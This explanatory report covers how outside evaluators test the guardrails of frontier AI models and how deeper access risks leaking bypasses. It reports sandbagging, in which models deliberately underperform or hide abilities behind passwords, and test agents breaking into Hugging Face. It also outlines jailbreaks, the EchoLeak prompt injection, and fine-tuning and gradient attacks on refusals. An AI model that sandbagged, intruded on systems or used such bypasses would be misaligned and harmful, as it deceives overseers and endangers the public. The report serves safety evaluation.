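# Evaluator access to AI models and the risk of exposing guardrail bypasses

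## Guardrails, evaluators and levels of access

Companies that sell access to large language models try to stop the models from helping with certain tasks, such as making a pathogen more dangerous or breaking into a hospital's computers. A guardrail is any measure with this purpose. Developers test their own guardrails, and many now let outsiders test them too. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, separate from the developer, that examines what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its guardrails work.

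How much an evaluator finds depends a lot on what the developer lets them see and switch off. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account will probably miss weaknesses that a patient attacker finds later. Access to the filters' scores, or to a version of the model that never refuses, improves their chances of finding those weaknesses first. But an evaluator who finds one then knows a working way past the guardrails of a publicly available commercial product, and may also have access to a model with no guardrails. Both would be useful to the people the guardrails are meant to stop.

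### From a harmful request to a harmful answer

A request to a commercial model, such as a question about how to grow a dangerous pathogen, typically goes first to a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that scores text and blocks what it scores as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which one classifier reads only inputs and another reads only outputs. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, they can amend the constitution and generate new training data from it. They also trained the classifiers on large pools of harmless text so that they would be less likely to block harmless requests, such as questions about biology homework.

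If the requester has disguised the question well enough, the input classifier lets it through to the main model. The model may still decline to answer because of refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. If it starts to answer anyway, the output classifier scores the text as it streams out and can cut the answer off partway.

Each classifier in this design sees half of the conversation, and an answer can look innocent without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes newer classifiers that score the whole exchange, in two stages, so that the costlier one examines only what a cheaper one has flagged. The researchers also tried linear probes, which are weighted sums of the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes). They set every system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real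 chatbot conversations, and then compared how often attacks got through. The best probe came close to the separate classifiers. A probe and a separate classifier also made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, which matters more than it may seem. Take two filters that each miss one attack in ten. If they miss the same attacks, the pair still misses one in ten; if their misses have nothing to do with each other, the pair misses one in a hundred. (These numbers are invented, and real filters fall somewhere in between.)

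A developer can still act on a user's account after the model has given a harmful answer. Account-level measures are slow, but they can catch someone who needs two hundred attempts to get past the guardrails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, describes a measure that combines warning signs from across a user's conversations, for cases where no single message reveals the user's intent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also make the model refuse more broadly for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A developer can also suspend the account, or withhold the riskiest functions from most accounts from the start. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

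A claim that somebody "jailbroke" a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were running. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card on the main model alone, with the production classifiers off, and states that the results measure one layer. An input that gets past the model's refusal training may still fail against the public product.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and altered models

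A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a model to give help its guardrails should block. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, stresses that a jailbreak doesn't change the model itself and that its effect ends with the session.

Anyone who has the text of a jailbreak can reuse it or share it after the evaluation session ends, and it may keep working until the developer fixes the vulnerability. A universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests instead of just one, is the most useful to an attacker.

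In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party, and the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a document, and the model follows them. Hurel and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security Labs found in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant in 2025. An outsider's email could lead the assistant to leak a company's internal files and messages. Here too the attack leaves the model unchanged, but the planted text remains and can affect models that read it later.

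Definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking vary. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which is close to what the RUSI paper means by a jailbreak, and "indirect" for hidden instructions in third-party content. The model's average success rate in withstanding indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, but attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of withstanding *n* of them would be 0.9979 to the power *n*, or about 81% for a hundred attempts and 12% for a thousand. Real attempts are neither, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests give the model credit only if it withstands every attack in a budget of *n*.

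Altering the model itself takes deeper access. Someone with that access can poison the training data, insert a backdoor or strip out safety controls, and everyone who later uses that copy gets the altered model. Hurel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose maker claimed to have further trained an open model, GPT-J 6B, on data about malware.

Developers produce helpful-only models, which are versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Testers use them to measure what the model could do if its refusals failed. Anyone with access to a helpful-only model can misuse it without a jailbreak.

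### Who evaluates, and why developers let them in

Some evaluators work for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Others are nonprofits, including METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Evaluators also include companies such as Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking models. University and independent researchers test models too, but Hurel and colleagues note that strict access rules have held back their testing.

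Developers have practical reasons to give outside evaluators access. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, lists confirming the developer's own tests, trying methods the developer did not use, and supplying expertise it lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons and adds public trust. Companies have an interest in saying this, but outsiders do find flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then found that combining them with an attack on the AI agent worked about half the time.

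Outside pressure also accounts for some of the access. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information and time. In September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In the summer before the accord, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

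Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that autumn to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these cover model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics thought this fell well short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four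 seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own.

### Access levels, and the switch they leave out

In announcements like these, "access" can mean entry to an office, a login or the ability to inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposed three levels of access to define the term more precisely. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

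AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can send inputs and see outputs, but they can't see the model's internals. AL1 includes the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), helpful-only variants, the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off, and at least 20 business days of testing. An evaluator could ask a model the same hundred questions with its classifiers on and then off, and count the harmful answers each time. The minimal information still includes the architecture of the developer's filters and figures on how well they perform. Actual evaluations have often fallen short of even this level. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

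AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators see some of the model's internals, including the safety classifiers' responses and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each possible next fragment of text. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic and OpenAI shared classifier scores, details of how the guardrails fit together and lists of known vulnerabilities with UK AISI and CAISI.

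AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can read and change the model's activations and use its gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would shift the result. They can remove the safety classifiers and test them separately, and they see filter thresholds and full internal reports. The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can stay on the developer's servers, because evaluators can work on site or through an interface. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. The nearest example since then is Goodfire's work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes a team of interpretability researchers who will analyse model internals there, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

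Each deeper level shows more about where and why a guardrail fails, but the definitions of the levels are not yet settled. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels and put raw chain of thought at AL2. METR's arrangement with Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on the scale, because METR's staff can see far more of the company than most evaluators can, but not the model architecture, which belongs to AL3.

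The access levels mostly track how far an evaluator can see inside the model, which is separate from how many of its guardrails are off. Charnock and colleagues classify use of a helpful-only model as black-box access (AL1), along with use of an unfiltered endpoint, a connection to a model with some or all of its safety classifiers switched off. This fits their definitions, since the evaluator sees only outputs. But a reader could easily assume that AL1 is the harmless level, when an evaluator at AL1 may be able to use a model that will answer nearly anything.

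| | Guardrails on | Some or all guardrails off |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only** | The public product, or the same product before release | A helpful-only model or an unfiltered endpoint |
| **Some or all internals** | Safety classifier scores alongside each reply | Activations or gradients of a helpful-only model |

A developer who grants AL2 access in effect also lets the evaluator remove the model's refusals, because an evaluator who can fine-tune the model on any data can train them away.

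### What can escape

In a RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues list "jailbreak/safety bypass" among seven security risks of third-party access. The others are model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, model manipulation, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it is needed. They based the list on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their example of a bypass, EchoLeak, did not involve a leak from an evaluator.

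The bypass, the harmful outputs it produced, and the access itself can all leak when an evaluator tests guardrails, and each needs a different remedy.

A bypass finding is an evaluator's knowledge of a way past a guardrail and the records that show it works. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning datasets, bypass strategies and classifier weaknesses could aid misuse if evaluators store them badly. How much a leak matters depends on whether a bypass found under special access transfers to the public product. A developer who learns of the bypass in time can patch the guardrail so that the bypass no longer works.

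An evaluator who gets past a biology guardrail may have a transcript containing the information the guardrail was meant to withhold, and that transcript stays dangerous even if the developer later patches the model. The same risk arises when developers share full transcripts of their internal tests with evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that these files may contain hazardous details about particular pathogens.

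Access can be misused through a stolen password, an account that nobody closed, or an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for their own purposes. A developer can easily revoke a login once someone notices the problem, but leaked weights are much harder to take back. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

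The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of what an unguarded model can do, although it happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved no theft. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company's production guardrails were turned off for the test. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those guardrails would have prevented the incident.

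## What each depth of access shows about a guardrail

OpenAI knew which guardrails were off during the Hugging Face break-in because it had turned them off. An outside evaluator with an ordinary customer account doesn't know which ones are running, so even a simple refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose the evaluator asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and gets a polite paragraph with nothing useful in it. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, or its refusal training may have made it decline a question it could have answered. It is also possible that a safety classifier blocked the request and the paragraph is a stock message.

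If the model lacks the knowledge, no jailbreak can extract it, although the next model may have it. If the model refused, a jailbreak may change its answer. If only the classifier blocked the answer, the product's safety on that topic depends on a single filter. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, pointed out that black-box access hides a system's components, so an evaluator can't study the filters separately from the model. Much of the value of deeper access comes from being able to study the components separately.

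### Outputs and visible reasoning

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can prove that its guardrails can fail by finding a single harmful answer, but somebody has to decide whether the answer is harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models and scored the replies in several ways. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock phrase of refusal counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. They had no independently labelled answers to check the judges against, so the lower figure may also be wrong.

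The model's raw chain of thought often helps explain why a request failed, which outputs alone don't show. If the model writes that the request is dangerous and that it will keep its answer vague, that suggests a refusal. If it tries hard to work out the procedure but gets it wrong, it more likely lacks the ability. If there is no reasoning at all, an input filter probably stopped the request before it reached the model.

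Reasoning traces can also expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its scores alone would have given Apollo no reason for caution. But 52% of its reasoning traces contained clear signs that it suspected it was being tested, while none of the comparison samples did.

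A written chain of thought is only text that the model produced. Casper and colleagues noted that when language models explain their decisions, the explanations tend not to match how the models reached them. If a reasoning trace contains "I don't know how to do this", that is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but an evaluator would do better to check.

### Removing one guardrail at a time

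An evaluator can check with a helpful-only model. If it gives a good answer to the pathogen question, the model has the ability and a guardrail was blocking it in the public product. The evaluator learns less from a bad answer, because models often do better with more effort or better tools. In one UK AISI test of hacking skills that OpenAI cites, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound.

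The helpful-only model shows what the guardrails are holding back, but not which guardrail is doing it. For that the evaluator has to be able to switch the safety classifiers off as well. With both options there are four versions of the system to test, and each of them measures something different:

| | Classifiers on | Classifiers off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model** | The whole system, as a customer meets it | Refusal training alone |
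| **Helpful-only model** | The classifiers alone | What the model is able to do |

In the pathogen example, if none of the four versions answers the question, the model probably lacks the ability. If only the helpful-only model with its classifiers off answers, either refusal training or the classifiers would have been enough to stop the request. If the ordinary model answers with the classifiers off, its refusal training doesn't block this question. If the helpful-only model answers with the classifiers on, the classifiers don't block it, and the public product relies on the model's own refusal.

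The helpful-only model is especially useful for testing an output classifier because it produces harmful text every time it is asked, if it has the ability. An ordinary model that refuses nine attacks in ten produces little harmful text to test the classifier on. However, the helpful-only model's answers may be plainer than those a jailbreak would draw out of the ordinary model, and plain text may be easier for a classifier to recognise.

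### A worked example with two layers

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has a large stock of attack inputs. The ordinary model complies with 10% of them, and the classifier misses 2% of them. If the two layers fail independently, 0.2% of the inputs get past both (0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002).

An evaluator who can test only the finished product and sends 1,000 inputs will see about two successes, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. A developer might reasonably release a product with the lowest rate in that range but hold it back at the highest, which is some thirty times greater.

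Now the evaluator puts the helpful-only model behind the same classifier. Every input produces a harmful answer unless the classifier stops it, so 1,000 inputs give about 20 misses, and the interval for the miss rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. The evaluator then sends another 1,000 inputs to the ordinary model with the classifier off and gets about 100 harmful answers, for an interval of about 8% to 12%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.2% again, but with a narrower range of roughly 0.12% to 0.32%. Testing only the finished product would take about 8,600 attempts, instead of 2,000, to get an equally precise estimate.

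The estimate holds only if the layers fail independently, and a disguise that gets an attack past the model may get it past the classifier for the same reason. In the worst case, the model complies with every input the classifier misses, and 2% of attacks get through, ten times the estimate. In the best case, the two never fail on the same input, and no attacks get through. Separate tests of each layer would give the same results in both cases, so the evaluator also has to test the whole system.

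If the classifier reads only inputs, an evaluator who can see its verdicts can measure the overlap with less effort. They take the 100 inputs the ordinary model complied with and count how many the classifier missed. A count of about 2 would be consistent with the model and the classifier failing independently, and a count of 20 would mean the overlap is complete.

### What a clean result is worth

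An evaluator who tests the finished product often finds that nothing gets through. This result puts an upper limit on the success rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 random attempts without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for treatments with no recorded side effects, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

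A limit of 1% is not very reassuring if attackers can try again. As with the prompt injections against Astra, small chances add up. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a 1% chance on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries. So even if all 300 of an evaluator's attempts fail, most people who spend an afternoon trying might still get past the product's guardrail.

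Real success rates also vary from request to request, so the same average can imply very different risks over repeated attempts. If every harmful request succeeds 1% of the time, 90 tries at each will unlock about 60% of them. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but 90 tries at each will unlock only 1% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a curve to how success rates vary, then uses a small sample to project the risk over many attempts.

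Experiments on small open models suggest that many harmful requests have low but real success rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when asked 10,000 times. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These models had no classifiers or account monitoring around them, and a commercial provider would probably notice a customer who asked the same forbidden question 10,000 times. But whether these models refused a request was clearly a matter of probability, which asking once could not have revealed.

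All these calculations assume that attackers learn nothing from failure, but real attackers drop what doesn't work and build on what nearly did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluations, warns that the curve of success against number of attempts differs between near-copies of one attack, independent variations and adaptive attacks, and recommends that evaluators set the number of attempts in advance. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a long history of machine-learning researchers publishing defences that withstood weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. In one case, a team defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate only for attempts like the evaluator's.

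OpenAI advises matching the test to the attacker the guardrail is meant to stop, with a stated budget and whatever tools such an attacker would build. It notes that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. For tests of what a model can do, it also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. That would be useful for guardrails too, since a bypass that works once in 500 tries is a serious problem if each try costs a few cents.

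### Scores instead of verdicts

The access described so far shows an evaluator only whether the classifier blocked something, while classifier scores also show how far it was from the blocking threshold. Suppose a classifier blocks everything it scores above 0.50 and misses two attacks, one scored 0.48 and the other 0.03. Without the scores, the evaluator couldn't tell the two misses apart, but they need different fixes. Lowering the threshold slightly would stop the first attack, though it would also block some more harmless requests. No sensible threshold would stop the second, because the classifier doesn't detect that it is harmful at all, so the developer will have to retrain the classifier.

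Scores also make weaknesses easier to find. When a searcher sees only a yes or no, nearly every attempt fails, and each failure reveals almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.2%, a verdict carries about 0.02 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a coin toss. A score changes with every attempt, so the searcher can see whether the last change helped, even when the classifier blocked both versions. NIST calls attacks in which the attacker sees only the final decision the "more restrictive" setting. It also notes that recent techniques can get past many classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries and no inside knowledge, so hiding the scores slows a search but doesn't prevent it.

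Access to scores helps an evaluator with limited time, who can find in a week what an outsider might need months to find. But the evaluator's success rate doesn't show how often a customer without scores would succeed, and any bypass found this way needs separate testing on the public product.

### Token probabilities

A classifier's score gives information about the filter, and token probabilities give similar information about the model's own refusals. An evaluator with access only to outputs can see only whether the model refused each time. In almost any test of reasonable size, a model that always refuses will look the same as one that refuses 9,999 times in 10,000. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write something else. Charnock and colleagues add that token probabilities let evaluators reach statistically significant results with fewer samples, which partly makes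 up for a short testing period.

Angell and colleagues measured very rare failures by altering the model's activations so that it gave harmful answers much more often. They sampled from the altered model, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, that answer counted as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would be nearly useless at that rate, since 500 answers would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

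The method needs activations as well as probabilities, so an evaluator with only log-probabilities couldn't use it in this form. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of one request. Rewording requests, without trying to attack the model, sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Activations and gradients

Once an evaluator knows how often the model complies with harmful requests, the developer will want to know why. The model may not have detected that a request was harmful, perhaps because the attacker disguised it well, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations can distinguish the two cases.

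Researchers studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found one pattern of activation that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model was going to refuse it. To check that the patterns were different, they gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern tended to change the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to leave it at no. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern mostly intact.

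This is useful to a developer because the model still contains the information needed to catch the attack. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harmfulness pattern directly, and it did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier made for the purpose. If a jailbreak hid the harm from the model completely, this kind of detector wouldn't help. An evaluator who could see only outputs couldn't advise the developer on whether to build such a detector.

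Evaluators tend to find the weaknesses they think of looking for. Gradients help with this problem because a program can follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box attack methods are slow ways of estimating gradients that an evaluator with white-box access could compute directly. Following gradients is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts. But the search can still find inputs that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be unlikely to try. If such a search finds nothing, the guardrail has passed a harder test than guessing by hand.

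### Fine-tuning

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. If the model then fails a biology test, the knowledge may be gone or only hard to reach. Trying more inputs can't prove that it is gone, because an untried input may still reach it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that use only inputs with tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, from which various methods had supposedly removed hazardous biology knowledge. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. After one of the better removal methods, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%, while the best of five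 input attacks raised it only to 28%, which on its own would have made the removal look successful.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. To make the test fairer, UK AISI supplied an attack that most of the researchers couldn't access, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. So if fine-tuning fails to bring out a harmful ability, an input attack will probably fail too. This makes fine-tuning a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve. The estimate can easily be too cautious, because a customer who can only type into a chat window may never recover nearly as much as fine-tuning does.

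All 65 models came from one small original, so the ratio may not hold for the largest commercial models. A model can also look robust because it has lost general ability. One removal method resisted nearly all the fine-tuning, but the models it produced struggled to write fluent text. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardised testing of tampering attacks and defences, measures how useful a model remains as well as how harmful it becomes.

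Fine-tuning can also expose deliberate underperformance, which a helpful-only model may not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which had learned to underperform unless the input contained a password. A second team tried to identify those two using outputs, varied prompts and probes of the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that had not learned to underperform. The probes did detect deception in one of the two underperforming models, but harmless quirks that the first team had trained in, such as a habit of using double negatives, caused false alarms.

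The detecting team then got permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, whereas training them not to refuse did not work. But the single correct answer also improved some of the innocent models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training a model on a few examples and measuring again therefore helps an evaluator find out what it can do, but doesn't reliably show whether it was concealing something. The researchers caution that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons.

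### Documents on the guardrails' design

All of these tests depend on the evaluator choosing what to test, and the evaluator can learn little from the model itself about what to choose. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean information about how a developer built and deployed a system, including its code, training data and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning as well.

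If a design document shows that the developer trained a classifier almost entirely on English text, the evaluator will test other languages on the first day, when they might otherwise have reached them in the third week or never. Internal test results also let the evaluator skip what the developer has already covered well and look for gaps. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it, can explain some failures to answer that would otherwise look like a lack of ability.

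An evaluator who measures a miss rate of 2% also needs documents that show whether the public product uses the same classifier with the same threshold. If the developer's own figure is 0.5%, either one of them made a mistake or they measured different things, and the details of the developer's method will usually show which.

Documents can't show that a guardrail works as described, so evaluators sometimes have to rely heavily on the developer's word. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement is useful, but much less so than seeing the results.

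### The argument over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, outside evaluators of the leading commercial models had, as far as was publicly known, only black-box access and some summary documents. Industry had argued that this level of access was about right. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

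Their central argument is that tests can find failures, but finding none shows little about the untested inputs, which are nearly all of the possible ones. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a black-box test does find a failure, the developer can mainly just train on that example, which may leave the cause in place. They concluded that audits should use deeper access when the stakes call for more scrutiny, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had. They also thought that developers could provide deeper access safely.

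mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone whose company audits algorithms this way, disagreed and called the paper a weird result of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a milder position and treated black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, partly because it captures how a system behaves in practice. Customers use the whole product, and in the example with two layers, only a test of the whole product could reveal that the same inputs got past both layers. That is a reason to keep black-box tests, but it doesn't show that they are enough. An evaluator who found two successes in 1,000 attempts still wouldn't know which layer was responsible.

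Later experiments have mostly supported Casper and colleagues. In 2024 much of their evidence that white-box attacks are stronger came from image recognition, and Che and colleagues have since supplied measurements for language models. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, matched specific techniques to the access each one needs and compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. This support isn't entirely independent, because Casper is an author of the tampering study, and both Casper and Tlaie helped write the paper that proposed the three access levels. A largely different group ran the sandbagging game, and its results are more mixed. The detectors did better once they could train the models, but they got most of their answers wrong even with access to the internals.

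## What tests with deep access have found

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Testing a leading commercial model in the same way requires the developer's cooperation. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of giving CAISI and UK AISI that kind of access, and both reported weaknesses that they then had to fix.

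### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work, much of it on the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the government testers several early versions of the classifiers and versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong guardrails. They used helpful-only models as a baseline for scoring how harmful a jailbreak's output was.

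The testers also had documentation covering the design of the guardrails, the vulnerabilities Anthropic already knew of, and the detailed content rules, including specific requests that the classifiers should block. They saw live classifier scores as they worked, and at critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic.

The testers found weaknesses before and after the classifiers went into use. Some attacks were prompt injections aimed at the classifiers instead of the main model. Others disguised harmful text so that the classifiers didn't recognise it, and some of these worked as universal jailbreaks. The testers also built automated systems that improve an attack step by step, and one of these turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

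Anthropic patched the prompt injections. For one of the universal jailbreaks, it instead restructured its guardrails to address the whole class of attack, because a patch would have stopped only that one. The whole-exchange classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published four months later, were meant to prevent this sort of disguise and may be part of that redesign.

It is less clear whether the testers needed deep access to find that jailbreak. Anthropic writes that deeper access made the testers more effective, but this is a judgement from experience. It doesn't report how many weaknesses they found, how long they took, or how they compared with testers who had less access. UK AISI also says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that the access helped, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements.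 All of these organisations have reasons to speak well of the arrangement, although a company is unlikely to invent weaknesses in its own product.

### OpenAI's guardrails

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the guardrails against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of the monitors, the models that check conversations for violations, so it could often see why a monitor had reached its verdict. OpenAI switched off individual guardrails for some tests and disabled account bans so that testers could continue after their conversations were flagged.

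UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. Testing the complete product was especially useful because UK AISI found configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing a classifier separately would not have revealed these errors.

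OpenAI strengthened the guardrails after each round of testing. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak of the full system, and it set off many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch and eventually ban a real attacker who tried the same thing.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent differently. The team used early access to the product to learn how the system fitted together, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had released and found the two security flaws mentioned earlier. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The early access seems to have helped mainly by teaching the testers about the design.

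OpenAI has since given similar access to private companies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations spent more than a month attacking the guardrails before the model's release in July 2026. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels in real time. UK AISI had the same access and could also read the exact wording of the policy. OpenAI reports that before launch it mitigated everything the four organisations found.

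OpenAI also spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly damaged the model's abilities. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

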